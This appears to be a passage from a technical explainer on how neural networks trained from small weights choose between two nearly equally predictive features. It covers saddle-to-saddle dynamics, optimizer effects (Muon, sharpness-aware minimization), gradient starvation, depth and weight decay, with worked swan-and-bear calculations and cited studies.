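So far the network has had enough hidden units for both modes. With a single hidden unit it can represent only one, and in a linear network the seed doesn't determine which, as long as the strengths differ at all.

Saxe and colleagues list the fixed points of a network that has fewer hidden units than modes. Each set of modes that could fill the available units has a family of fixed points, but only the family with the strongest modes is stable, and the others are saddles. In the animal example with one hidden unit, a network that has learned only "clawed animals eat meat" is at a fixed point, but the loss can still fall if the network shifts some of its weight to "tall animals are heavy". This holds however small the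 difference between s1 and s2. In the tilted pitchfork, by contrast, some networks get stuck in a second valley when the tilt is small.

Adding layers does not create such a valley. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys results for networks of any depth whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. In these networks, every fixed point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. With two modes of strength 1 and 0.9, the fixed points lie at four levels of loss: 0.905 with nothing learned, 0.5 with only the weaker mode, 0.405 with only the stronger, and zero with both. In deeper networks some of the saddles are very flat, so training can slow down near them and stop too early. A network stuck there might look as though its choice were permanent.

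Their classification assumes that all the strengths are different. The analysis in *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks* (2020) explicitly makes the same assumption, to limit the symmetry of the set of best solutions. Both therefore leave out the symmetric case, δ = 0.

### A ring of equal solutions

Take the network with one hidden unit and start it from small weights. As before, the incoming and outgoing weights soon become nearly equal, so two numbers describe the network: w1 for the tall-heavy mode and w2 for the claws-meat mode. The loss is

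½[(s1 − w1²)² + (s2 − w2²)² + 2w1²w2²]

The last term is the cost of mixing. A hidden unit that responds to both facts and feeds both guesses will also use height to guess about meat, and claws to guess about weight. If s1 = s2 = s, the loss simplifies to

½(s − R²)² + ½s²

where R² = w1² + w2². It depends only on R, the distance of the point (w1, w2) from the origin. The minimum is therefore a full circle of radius √s. The pure tall-heavy network is on the circle, the pure claws-meat network is on it too, and so is every mixture in between. The cost of mixing is exactly offset by the benefit of learning some of both.

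If the strengths are equal, training from a small start moves (w1, w2) straight outwards, so random starts spread evenly over all directions end up spread evenly around the circle. The preferences of many such networks would form a continuous spread rather than the two groups the pitchfork predicts. There is also no barrier between the pure solutions, so a small random push during training can move a network along the circle.

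Now let s1 be slightly larger. The training equations become

τ dw1/dt = w1(s1 − R²)

τ dw2/dt = w2(s2 − R²)

Dividing each equation by its weight and subtracting one from the other removes R and leaves an exact result for the ratio of the weights at any time during training:

w2/w1 = (starting ratio) × e^(−(s1−s2)t/τ)

Unless w1 starts at exactly zero, the ratio shrinks towards zero and the network ends with the stronger mode, but this may take a long time. With s1 = 1 and both weights starting at 0.001, the network reaches the neighbourhood of the circle after about 7 units of time. By then the ratio has fallen only to 0.50 if δ = 0.1, and to 0.93 if δ = 0.01. It falls to 0.01 after about 46 units in the first case and 460 in the second.

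*Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking* (2018) describes the same difficulty in representation learning models. A rotational symmetry gives a ring of equivalent minima, and a weak asymmetry turns the ring into a shallow valley with one preferred minimum. Training reaches the valley quickly, then moves slowly along it. If training stops early, a network with two nearly equal modes may therefore have learned a mixture that depends on its seed, although the final result does not.

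A network has two separate options instead of a ring only if something makes a mixture of the features worse than either feature alone, and nothing in a linear network of this kind does that.

### A different training rule changes the order

In all these calculations the stronger feature has the advantage because gradient descent makes each mode grow at a rate proportional to its strength. Other training rules don't do this, even with the same network and data.

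One of them is Muon, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight updates) that developers used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix and rescales it so that all its nonzero singular values are approximately 1. A direction in which the gradient is weak gets as large a step as one in which it is strong. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed an idealised version with exact rescaling and no momentum (Muon normally averages in past gradients), building on work by Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues. In a two-layer linear network that starts from almost zero, the weights a and b of every mode grow at rate 1 until their product reaches the mode's strength. So

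u(t) = min(t², s)

The modes grow at the same rate, and each stops when it reaches its full strength. A mode of strength 0.9 is fully learned at t = 0.95 and a mode of strength 1 at t = 1, so the weaker one finishes first. Until t = 0.95 the two have identical weights, and δ has no influence on which is ahead. The starting weights also have little influence, because each weight grows by the same fixed amount per unit of time, which keeps a small initial lead the same size. Under gradient descent, that lead would be multiplied as the weights grow.

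The derivation assumes that the starting weights are already aligned with the modes. The researchers also tested the full version of Muon on a nonlinear image network. They added a bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, so that both the pixel's position and the digit's shape identified the label in every training image. Then they tested the networks on images where the pixel's position indicated the wrong digit. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small batches of examples, more often predicted the digit that matched the shape, and the network trained with Muon more often predicted the digit that matched the pixel.

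Which rule was better at avoiding the pixel depended on how bright the pixel was. When the researchers made it brighter, Muon overtook stochastic gradient descent at recognising digits without the pixel. They suggest this happened because gradient descent favours the dominant feature, and a bright enough pixel becomes dominant. The experiment varied the two features' availability while keeping them equally predictive.

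Sharpness-aware minimization can reverse the order in which features are learned. At each step, it moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This is meant to find solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies the method in networks made of separate chains, like the two-chain network, trained on a single example. In this setting, a feature's strength is the size of its number in that example.

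They use a rescaled time, in which gradient flow makes the weight of a feature of strength s grow at the rate 2s. Under sharpness-aware minimization the rate becomes

2s(1 − ρs/n)

where n measures the overall size of the network's weights, with the stronger features counting for more. The correction is larger for stronger features. For two features, subtracting one rate from the other gives

2(s1 − s2)[1 − ρ(s1 + s2)/n]

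so the weaker feature grows faster whenever n is less than ρ(s1 + s2). With strengths 1 and 0.9, the changeover is at n = 1.9ρ. If all the weights start at the same value, that corresponds to a starting value of about ρ. Networks that start above it favour the stronger feature from the beginning. Those that start below about half of ρ shrink to zero and learn nothing. In between, the weaker feature grows faster first, and the stronger one takes over later as the weights grow.

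Moon and colleagues saw this sequence with five features of strengths 4 to 8, where each feature led in turn, from the weakest to the strongest. They also proved a lower bound on how far a weak feature can get ahead, and the bound often exceeded a factor of ten. It is smaller when the strengths are closer together, so two nearly equal features should show a much milder effect.

With random starting weights, the order in which the network amplified features depended on the seed. With one seed, a network with six features amplified the second to the sixth in order but skipped the fourth, and with another seed it began with the third. In the single-example case, if training succeeds and the weights settle into a fixed direction, the network ends up favouring the strongest feature whatever the seed.

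A variant of the method does give the seed a lasting effect. It shifts every weight by the same amount ρ instead of moving the whole set a total distance ρ. Moon and colleagues proved that, in a two-layer network where the two weights in each chain start equal and positive, a chain grows only if its weights start above ρ. Chains that start below ρ shrink to zero. Among those that grow, the strongest eventually dominates. If the stronger feature starts just below ρ and the weaker one just above it, the network ends up relying on the weaker feature however long training lasts.

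## From saddle to saddle: whether the second feature is learned later

When a network starts from very small weights, its loss often stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and then stays flat at a lower level until the next drop. The usual explanation is that training moves the network from near one saddle to near another, and that the network learns one more thing each time. If this explanation applies to the swans and bears, a network that relies only on shape is on a flat stretch and will learn colour later.

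The first flat stretch and the drop after it are the slow start and steep rise of the S-shaped learning curve. The network then settles near a second saddle, where the weights it has not yet used are still small and have to grow in the same way. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), the wait near each saddle in these networks is proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale of the weights, while the duration of each drop does not depend on that scale.

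### A theorem for the first step

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied linear networks of any depth as the scale of the initial weights shrinks to zero. They measure a network's complexity by its rank, the number of modes it uses. They proved that if one mode is strictly stronger than all the others, the network leaves the all-zero saddle along a path on which it behaves like a network with one unit in each hidden layer, and comes arbitrarily close to a saddle of rank one. This happens with probability 1 in networks of two or three layers. For deeper networks they could prove only a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out that gradient flow gets stuck at zero or at a saddle connected to it.

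The limiting path is the same for every seed, apart from a rotation that changes which combinations of hidden units carry the signal without affecting the output. So in this limit the network learns the stronger feature first in every run, for any nonzero δ, however small.

The length of the first wait depends strongly on depth. Jacot and colleagues found that the wait is of order ln(1/ε) with two layers and 1/ε^(L−2) with L > 2 layers. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, that is about 7 units of time for two layers, 1,000 for three and a million for four.

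They conjecture that the same thing happens at every later saddle, with the rank rising in steps until the network reaches a global minimum. In one of their simulations, a four-layer network learned a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, and its loss had three flat stretches. Two problems make the conjecture hard to prove. The random start ensures that the network leaves the first saddle in a typical direction, but it might still approach the second from an unusual direction that does not lead onwards. Also, in networks with more than two layers, the loss curves upwards in some directions around the later saddles, unlike around the saddle at zero.

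### The whole path, for separate chains

Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved the complete sequence for a simpler kind of network, in which each feature has its own chain of two weights, as in the two-chain swan-and-bear network. Their theorem also covers correlated features, which the calculations for separate modes left out.

In the limit of small starting weights, the path can be found by keeping a running total for each feature. The total adds up, over time, the rate at which the loss would fall if the feature's weight in the output increased, with time measured in units of ln(1/ε). The totals start at zero and change at constant speeds while the network is near a saddle. When a total reaches +1 or −1, the network jumps to the lowest loss it can achieve using only the features whose totals are at +1 or −1, with weights of the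 matching sign. The totals then change at new speeds.

For the swans and bears, suppose as before that shape and colour make their mistakes independently. Shape's total rises at a speed of 0.90 and colour's at 0.81. Shape's total reaches 1 at time 1.11, when colour's is at 0.90. The network jumps to the shape-only saddle, where the loss is 0.19. From then on colour's total rises much more slowly, because shape already explains most of what colour could have explained. The speed is colour's strength minus the part that shape covers:

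0.81 − 0.729 × 0.90 = 0.154

where 0.729 is the correlation between the two features. The remaining 0.10 takes another 0.65 units of time, so the network learns colour at time 1.76. If the features had been uncorrelated, it would have learned colour at time 1.23, only 0.12 after shape. The correlation makes the pause between them about five times as long.

The network in this example adds one feature at a time, but on some data sets a network also drops features it has already learned. Pesme and Flammarion give an example in which the network first gives one feature a weight of 0.2, then drops it and gives the other a weight of 1.6. It then brings the first feature back with the opposite sign, ending at −0.2 and 2. Pesme and Flammarion also prove that a network learns features one by one in order of size, without dropping any, when the features are close to uncorrelated and the target weights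 differ by enough. Two features that predict almost equally well may have target weights too close for this result to apply.

All of this describes the limit as ε goes to zero, and the theorem does not give the speed at which real networks approach that limit. In Pesme and Flammarion's experiments, the agreement worsened quickly after each saddle.

### Why a wide network can act like a narrow one

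Jacot and colleagues' theorem and the separate-chain result both concern linear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give an account that also covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and the attention layers used in transformers. They measure complexity by the number of effective units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that scans the image) or an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer).

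The account starts from the fact that every fixed point of a narrow network reappears, many times over, in every wider network of the same type. For example, a network with one hidden unit may be at a fixed point where it has learned "tall animals are heavy" as well as one unit can. If we add a second unit with all its weights at zero, the output does not change and the gradient for the new weights is zero, so the wider network is at a fixed point too. We also get a fixed point if we instead copy the first unit's incoming weights to the new unit and divide the outgoing weight between the two. Zhang and colleagues list four such constructions, some of which work only for certain kinds of unit.

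They also show that gradient flow preserves some relations between units. Identical units stay identical, and a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero, provided that such a unit outputs zero for every input. In linear networks, if one unit's weights are a weighted sum of the others', that remains true throughout training. Each relation defines an invariant manifold, a region of weight space that gradient flow never leaves, and inside it the wide network computes a function that a narrower network could also compute.

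The staircase follows if training stays close to these regions. The network leaves a saddle with one effective unit and moves along a region with two, until it nears the best solution that two units can express. That solution is a saddle if a third unit would help. The results about the fixed points and the regions are exact for networks of any depth. Zhang and colleagues support the claim that training stays near the regions with a partly heuristic analysis of two-layer networks and with simulations.

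### How much of the weaker feature is left over

In the linear case, what keeps the network near such a region is that stronger modes grow faster. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 4 measures how well this works. While all the weights are small, the part of them that lies along a mode of strength s grows as e^(st). If the weights start at size ε, the strongest mode reaches a size of order one at

t = ln(1/ε)/s1

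By then the weaker mode has grown from ε to

ε e^(s2 t) = ε^(1 − s2/s1)

The leftover along the weaker mode is of order ε^δ, where δ is the relative advantage. For any positive δ, the leftover vanishes as ε goes to zero, in agreement with the limit theorems. But when δ is small, the leftover may not be small even if ε is.

A mode's weight in the output is the product of its weights in the two layers, so the leftover in the output is ε^(2δ), the square of the leftover in each layer. The table omits the constant factor, which varies with the random initialization.

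| δ | Leftover in the weights, ε = 10⁻³ | Leftover in the output, ε = 10⁻³ | Leftover in the weights, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Leftover in the output, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

When one feature is twice as strong as the other, the network has learned almost nothing about the weaker one by the time it learns the stronger. With δ = 0.1 and starting weights of 0.001, it has already learned a quarter of the weaker one by then. With δ = 0.01, it learns the two together, and reducing the starting weights a thousandfold hardly changes this.

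A realistic run of the swan-and-bear network doesn't pause at the shape-only saddle. If all four weights start at 0.001, the loss falls from 1 to a little under 0.15 in one drop and then drifts down to 0.14. It doesn't linger at 0.19, the loss at the saddle, because by the time shape's weight in the output is about 0.7, colour's is already about 0.2. The pause appears only if the seed gives shape a large head start, or if the starting weights are far smaller than those used in practice.

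*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) studies a network that learns to write a matrix as a product. It gives an explicit condition under which the network passes through a period when it has learned the stronger component but not the weaker one, up to a chosen error. For strengths of 1 and 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the condition requires a starting product below about 10⁻¹⁹, and the S-shaped curves give a similar threshold.

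The layers need not keep two nearly equal modes separate. Wendin and Altafini show that when two strengths are close, the pair stays approximately separate from all the other modes, but the directions that successive layers use within the pair need not line up with each other. These directions nearly line up when the strengths are well separated.

Zhang and colleagues simulated networks with three modes whose strengths followed a power law, 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ), rescaled to add up to one. At κ = 1 the loss of a linear network had clear flat stretches. Lowering κ made the strengths more equal and the flat stretches shorter. At κ = 0 only the first flat stretch, near the all-zero saddle, was left, and the network went directly from zero effective units to three. A relative advantage of δ = 0.1 between the first two modes corresponds to κ of about 0.15.

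They also trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. The loss dropped abruptly twice, with a flat stretch in between that was longer for digits that are hard to distinguish. The strength that governs this second wait was 1.38 for 3 and 5, compared with 3.90 for 0 and 1. The flat stretches appeared both in linear networks and in networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The two drops occurred as a first and then a second direction grew in the first layer's weights.

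### When the random start separates the units

Some networks have a staircase even when all the strengths are equal. In a linear network, a unit's contribution to the output is an outgoing weight times an incoming weight. Zhang and colleagues also analyse units whose contribution is quadratic in the incoming weights, including units that square their weighted sum and linear self-attention, a simplified version of the attention layer in transformers.

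Near zero, the growth rate of such a unit depends on how large it already is. The simplest equation of this kind is

dv/dt = v²

which has the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t) from a starting value v₀. Take two units that start at 0.001 and 0.0009. The first reaches 1 at t = 999, and at that moment the second is still at 0.009. If the second had started at 0.00099, only 1% behind, it would be at 0.09. Under the linear equation dv/dt = v, the second unit would have reached 0.9 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, because exponential growth keeps the ratio between the two fixed.

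The corresponding result, Proposition 5, states that when one unit reaches order one, all the others are still of order ε. It assumes that the data contain both positive and negative directions, so that a unit can grow whatever the initial sign of its outgoing weight. The derivation uses a conserved quantity to reduce each unit to a single equation, then compares when different units start to grow rapidly. This comparison is an order-of-magnitude argument, so the result is less firmly established than Theorem 4.

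Two predictions that distinguish this mechanism from the linear one held in simulations. When the strengths were all equal, the flat stretches of linear self-attention became shorter but did not disappear. Adding attention heads also shortened them, because the two largest random starting values tend to be closer together when there are more of them, while adding hidden units to a linear network made little difference.

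In a linear network, a feature's strength determines how fast it is learned, so two features of almost equal strength are learned at almost the same time. In the quadratic case, the seed makes different units take off at clearly different times, but the features within a unit are separated as poorly as in the linear case. In Zhang and colleagues' equations, if a unit's weight along the strongest direction, of strength s1, grows by a factor G, its weight along a direction of strength s2 grows by G^(s2/s1). When the first unit takes off, its weight along the weaker feature is therefore again of order ε^δ. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this unit would respond to a blend of shape and colour, in proportions that depend on the seed.

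If each feature already had its own unit, the time a unit takes to start growing rapidly would be inversely proportional to its feature's strength times the unit's starting size. A weaker feature could then be learned first if its unit started large enough, and shrinking all the starting weights by the same factor would not change the order.

Small weights are not enough to produce a staircase in every network. A two-layer network of tanh units, whose response flattens out for large inputs, behaves like a linear network near zero, and its weights line up along one direction at first. But such weights do not form an invariant manifold for tanh units, so the network need not stall near a saddle with one effective unit. Small weights are not necessary either. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large weights that used only a few directions, plus a small random disturbance. The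 loss fell at once, then levelled off and dropped in steps.

### Deep networks of ReLU units

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, examined how a deep ReLU network leaves the all-zero saddle. In the escape direction along which the loss falls fastest, the deeper layers have approximately rank one. In layer ℓ, the second-largest singular value is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4) relative to the largest. This bound is weak, since ℓ must be ten thousand times larger to make it ten times smaller.

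Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits from small initial weights, and the loss showed two saddles. After the first, a single direction dominated the weights of every layer, most strongly in layers four to six. A second dominant direction appeared towards the end of training. The flat stretches in the loss were more distinct with six layers than with four, and they suggest that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small initial weights for the loss to fall in distinct steps.

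The first layers can have rank higher than one. Bantzis and colleagues considered a three-layer network on eight points spaced evenly around a circle and labelled alternately +1 and −1. If every layer has rank one, the fastest possible escape speed is 0.414. A solution whose first layer has rank two escapes at speed 0.5, and wider networks were more likely to find it.

A deep layer of rank one passes on a single number for each photograph, but the layers before it may have computed that number from both shape and colour. An ordinary linear network with a single output is an even simpler case. It has only one mode to learn, and Zhang and colleagues note that its only saddle is the one at zero. A staircase in the loss is therefore evidence that the network learned several things in turn, but not that one of them was shape and another colour.

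In networks like these, the seed may also influence what the network learns first. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, describe networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, as happens with ReLU units and no bias terms. While the weights are tiny, they either shrink towards zero or turn towards one of a set of special directions. Their starting direction, not their starting size, determines which. Each special direction has its own set of starting points that lead to it, like the two sides of the basin boundary in the tilted pitchfork. When there is more than one special direction, reducing ε cannot remove the seed's influence on what the network learns first.

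Kumar and Haupt prove a similar result for later saddles where some hidden units have zero weights. Near such a saddle, those units' weights stay small for a long time and converge in direction. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved on to another saddle of the same kind. They say that proving the whole sequence for deep networks is an open problem.

### When the second feature is merely late

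A network with one effective unit and zero gradient may be at a saddle or at a local minimum, a point from which no small change lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues' embedding theorem allows both. Under gradient flow, the network will learn the second feature later if it is at a saddle, but not if it is at a local minimum. In linear networks with enough hidden units, every such point is a saddle if the second feature can lower the loss, so the network always learns that feature eventually.

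How late depends on how much there is left for it to explain. Near the shape-only saddle of the two-chain network, colour's small weights grow at a rate equal to the size of its remaining strength, which is s2 minus the correlation between the features times s1. With independent mistakes this is 0.154, about a fifth of colour's original strength. Now suppose that shape fails only on photographs where colour also fails. The two features then disagree on just 45 of the 1,000 photographs, their correlation is 0.91, and colour's remaining strength is

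0.81 − 0.91 × 0.90 = −0.009

The minus sign means that the best network gives colour a small negative weight. By Pesme and Flammarion's procedure, colour's total now has to fall from 0.90 to −1 at a speed of 0.009. The network learns shape at time 1.11 and colour at about time 212, nearly 200 times later. Learning colour lowers the loss only from 0.1900 to 0.1895. Colour is formally learned later, but training would almost certainly stop before then.

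If a large head start instead takes the same network to the colour-only saddle, shape's remaining strength there is 0.90 − 0.91 × 0.81 = 0.163, and shape's small weights grow about 18 times as fast as colour's would at the shape-only saddle. A run that stops early could still end up relying on colour alone. With more training, the network would learn shape and almost entirely stop relying on colour, since nothing in this network makes the small weights of an unlearned but useful feature shrink.

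## When learning one feature shuts out the other

A network can rely permanently on one of two useful features only if something stops the other feature's weights from growing. Overlap between the features slows this growth, and would stop it if colour carried no information that shape lacks. Having too few hidden units could also prevent the network from learning a feature, but in a linear network with a single hidden unit, the stronger mode gradually displaces the weaker one, so the random seed has no lasting effect. The other possible causes are weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, and a training loss whose gradient fades.

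### A loss whose gradient fades

The calculations so far used the squared error. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss instead. For a label of +1 or −1, let m be the network's output times the label, so that m is large when the network is confidently right. The loss on one photograph is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the photograph contributes to the gradient in proportion to

1/(1 + e^m)

This is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5. If shape alone brings every photograph to m = 5, the colour weights receive a signal 75 times weaker than at the start.

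*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analysed a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction also contain a second. In its equations, the weight that detects the common feature appears in the denominator of the rarer feature's growth rate, so learning the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network with 500 hidden ReLU units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training did not restore the curve, nor did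 weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or a different optimizer.

Their theory covers very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move and the output is a linear function of them. By their definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger would reduce the trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that when two features are slightly coupled and unequal in strength, the stronger one starves the weaker one. The definition compares the end results of training on different data. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that they did not explicitly show the gradients diminishing during training.

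In this theory, the seed does not affect which feature starves the other. Cross-entropy with weight decay has a single minimum when the output is linear in the weights, so every run ends with the same learned responses. The response to the stronger feature is larger, and there is no second state in which the response to the weaker one is larger. A fading gradient alone therefore cannot explain an exclusive choice that depends on the seed.

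Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the square of the output. Under this penalty, the best output has the same moderate size for every example. A straight boundary cannot achieve that, because it gives large outputs to points far from it and small outputs to points near it. With the new penalty, their network learned the curved boundary again. They note that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring the weaker features may prevent overfitting if the test data share the dominant one.

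*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) groups gradient starvation with later studies in which networks learn a simple shortcut before a more complicated rule. It adds that fitting the training data, learning the real signal and memorising noise can progress at different rates.

### Two features that do the same job

A small model illustrates what depth adds. Suppose shape and colour are both always right, but colour gives a weaker signal. Shape is +1 for a swan and −1 for a bear, while colour is +0.9 and −0.9. The predictive strengths are then s1 = 1 and s2 = 0.9, so δ is 0.1, though here it measures a difference in signal size rather than reliability.

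Each feature has its own chain of L weights. The weights in shape's chain are all positive and equal to a1, and those in colour's chain are all positive and equal to a2. Gradient flow keeps the weights within a chain equal. With squared error, the two chains share one error,

R = 1 − s1 a1^L − s2 a2^L

and each weight follows

da_i/dt = s_i R a_i^(L−1)

Let ρ = ln(a1/a2), which is positive when shape's weights are larger. Dividing each equation by its own weight gives the rate at which ln a_i changes, and subtracting one from the other gives

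dρ/dt = R (s1 a1^(L−2) − s2 a2^(L−2))

At L = 2 both powers equal 1, and the equation becomes dρ/dt = R(s1 − s2). The lean drifts towards shape while any error remains, at a rate that does not depend on ρ. A small lean towards colour does not grow, so there is no instability and no basin boundary. If both weights start at 0.001, training ends with a1 = 0.90 and a2 = 0.46, and shape supplies 81% of the output. This percentage varies smoothly with the starting weights.

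With L = 3 or more, the larger weight also gets the larger push. Let g be the geometric mean of a1 and a2, so that a1 = g e^(ρ/2) and a2 = g e^(−ρ/2), and let s̄ be the mean of the two strengths. For small ρ,

dρ/dt ≈ R g^(L−2) [(s1 − s2) + (L − 2) s̄ ρ]

This is the linear part of a tilted pitchfork. The term s1 − s2 provides the tilt, and the term in ρ makes any lean grow. The two cancel at the basin boundary,

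ρ = −(s1 − s2)/((L − 2) s̄)

The factor R g^(L−2) changes during training but multiplies both terms, so the boundary does not move. Without the approximation, the boundary lies at a1/a2 = (s2/s1)^(1/(L−2)). For δ = 0.1, shape must start with at least 90% of colour's weight in a network with L = 3, about 95% with L = 4, and 97% with L = 6. The stronger feature can therefore overcome only a smaller initial disadvantage in a deeper network.

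To see how sharp the boundary is, take L = 3 and start colour's weights at 0.001. If shape's weights start at 0.00095, shape ends up supplying practically all of the output, and colour about six millionths of it. If they start at 0.00085, colour supplies practically all of it. With L = 2, the same two starts would leave shape with 80% and 76%. The sharpness comes from a conserved quantity. At L = 3,

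1/(s1 a1) − 1/(s2 a2)

never changes during training. When the weights are tiny, both terms are about a thousand, and a difference of a few per cent between them is large compared with the final values. Both features end up supplying at least a tenth of the output only if shape starts with between 89.9% and 90.1% of colour's weight.

The model lacks the other half of the pitchfork, since nothing in it resists a large lean. The lean stops changing because R falls to zero, which happens at every point on the curve s1 a1^L + s2 a2^L = 1. A network that has chosen colour fits the training data perfectly, so no gradient is left to correct it. The derivation of the boundary doesn't use the formula for R, so the boundary is the same under cross-entropy. There R becomes 1/(1 + e^m), which shrinks but never reaches zero, so the L = 2 network keeps drifting towards shape, but extremely slowly. If all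 the weights start at 0.001, raising m from 5 to 10 takes about 36 times as long as reaching 5 did, and moves ρ by only about 0.035.

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, studied nearly the same equations. Their network chooses between two pathways for the same feature, so δ is zero. They plotted trajectories from 100 random starts at depths of 2, 3, 8 and 13. At depth 2 the pathways shared the feature, and as depth increased, more runs ended with almost all of it in one pathway. With infinitely wide layers, the pathways start out identical and share the feature evenly, but at finite width, chance differences in the starting weights break the symmetry.

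Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that timing also matters by temporarily freezing one of two pathways. In a network with four layers of weights, freezing a pathway for the first 150 epochs (passes through the data) left the other pathway carrying every feature permanently. Freezing it between epochs 750 and 900 changed almost nothing. They also combined an early freeze with permanent damage that prevented the other pathway from carrying one feature. The frozen pathway later learned only that feature, because it could still learn only where some error remained.

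Gradient flow may exaggerate how permanent such choices are. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, examined the same kind of network with finite steps. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness (its largest curvature) exceeds 2 divided by the step size. For a feature of strength 1, a solution that uses one pathway has sharpness L. Splitting the feature evenly between H pathways multiplies this by H^(2/L−1), which for two pathways is 0.79 at L = 3 and 0.54 at L = 20. With large steps, the network first concentrates the feature in one pathway, as gradient flow predicts. It then oscillates, which moves part of the feature to the other pathway until the solution is flat enough to be stable. Kim and Lee saw the same sequence in a small network of tanh units.

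### The same boundary in a nonlinear network

Linear chains are far from practical classifiers, but Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result in *Modality Competition* for a nonlinear classifier trained with cross-entropy. Their network receives two kinds of input, such as an image and a text, and adds the signals from two separate sets of hidden units. Each unit's response is proportional to the qth power of its input near zero, where q is at least 3, and linear for large inputs.

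For each class and each kind of input, let Γ be the largest overlap between a unit's weights and the feature that identifies the class, and let d be a measure of the feature's strength. The network learns the input with the larger starting value of

Γ d^(1/(q−2))

The boundary in the chain model is where a s^(1/(L−2)) is equal for the two features, so q takes the place of L. Both results come from the same growth equation, in which a weight grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself, with an exponent greater than one.

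By the time one overlap has become large, the other is still near its starting size. Huang and colleagues proved that it stays there until training has almost converged, while the network classifies every training example correctly. The network has some chance of learning the weaker input instead, even when the other is much stronger. The inputs also compete separately for each class, so one network may rely on images to recognise some classes and on text to recognise others.

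They also trained networks to classify shop items from images and text descriptions, and a network trained on text alone did better than one trained on both. When tested on its own, the image half of the joint network had zero accuracy on some classes that a network trained only on images had recognised.

### What weight decay adds

Weight decay subtracts λ a_i from the growth rate of each weight, where λ sets the strength of the decay. It shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the equation for ρ and leaves the basin boundary unchanged. But it prevents the error from reaching zero. R instead settles where the remaining push on the weights balances the decay, and this small push can keep changing the network long after it has fitted the data.

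Take a network that has settled on colour, the weaker feature. At L = 2, colour's weights are steady when s2 R = λ. If shape's weights are tiny, they grow at the rate

s1 R − λ = λ(s1 − s2)/s2

which is positive for any advantage. The wrong choice is therefore unstable and the network eventually corrects it, but very slowly. With λ = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the rate is about 0.0001 per unit of time. If shape's weights were a hundredth the size of colour's, they would take about 41,000 units to catch up, although learning colour took only about 7.

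At L = 3 the push on shape's weights is s1 R a1², while the decay is λ a1. Colour's weights are steady when s2 R a2 = λ, so the push on shape exceeds the decay only if s1 a1 is greater than s2 a2. If a1 is below 90% of a2, shape's weights shrink towards zero, and the push falls faster than the decay as they shrink, so the network keeps relying on colour however long it trains.

Decay can also prevent a deep network from learning anything. At L = 3, while R is still close to 1, a weight grows only if it starts above λ/s. A weight that starts at 0.001 will not grow if λ is 0.01.

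### Features that only partly overlap

Actual features rarely duplicate each other completely. Suppose now that shape and colour are each right on 95% of the photographs and make their mistakes independently, so both have strength s = 0.9 and their correlation is c = 0.81. Let a be the weight in shape's chain and b the weight in colour's. At L = 3, the training equation with weight decay is

da/dt = a²(s − a³ − c b³) − λa

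and the equation for b is the same with a and b exchanged. The features are equally strong, so there is a shared state with a = b, which satisfies a(s − (1 + c)a³) = λ.

To test whether the shared state is stable, increase a by a tiny amount u and decrease b by the same amount. Keeping only the terms proportional to u gives

du/dt = [λ − 3a⁴(1 − c)] u

The shared state is stable against this change while λ is below 3a⁴(1 − c) and unstable above it. The a⁴ term is the pull back towards balance, which comes from the part of the target that each feature explains alone. It vanishes when c = 1, so with complete overlap any positive decay destabilises the shared state. For the numbers above, the threshold is λ = 0.156.

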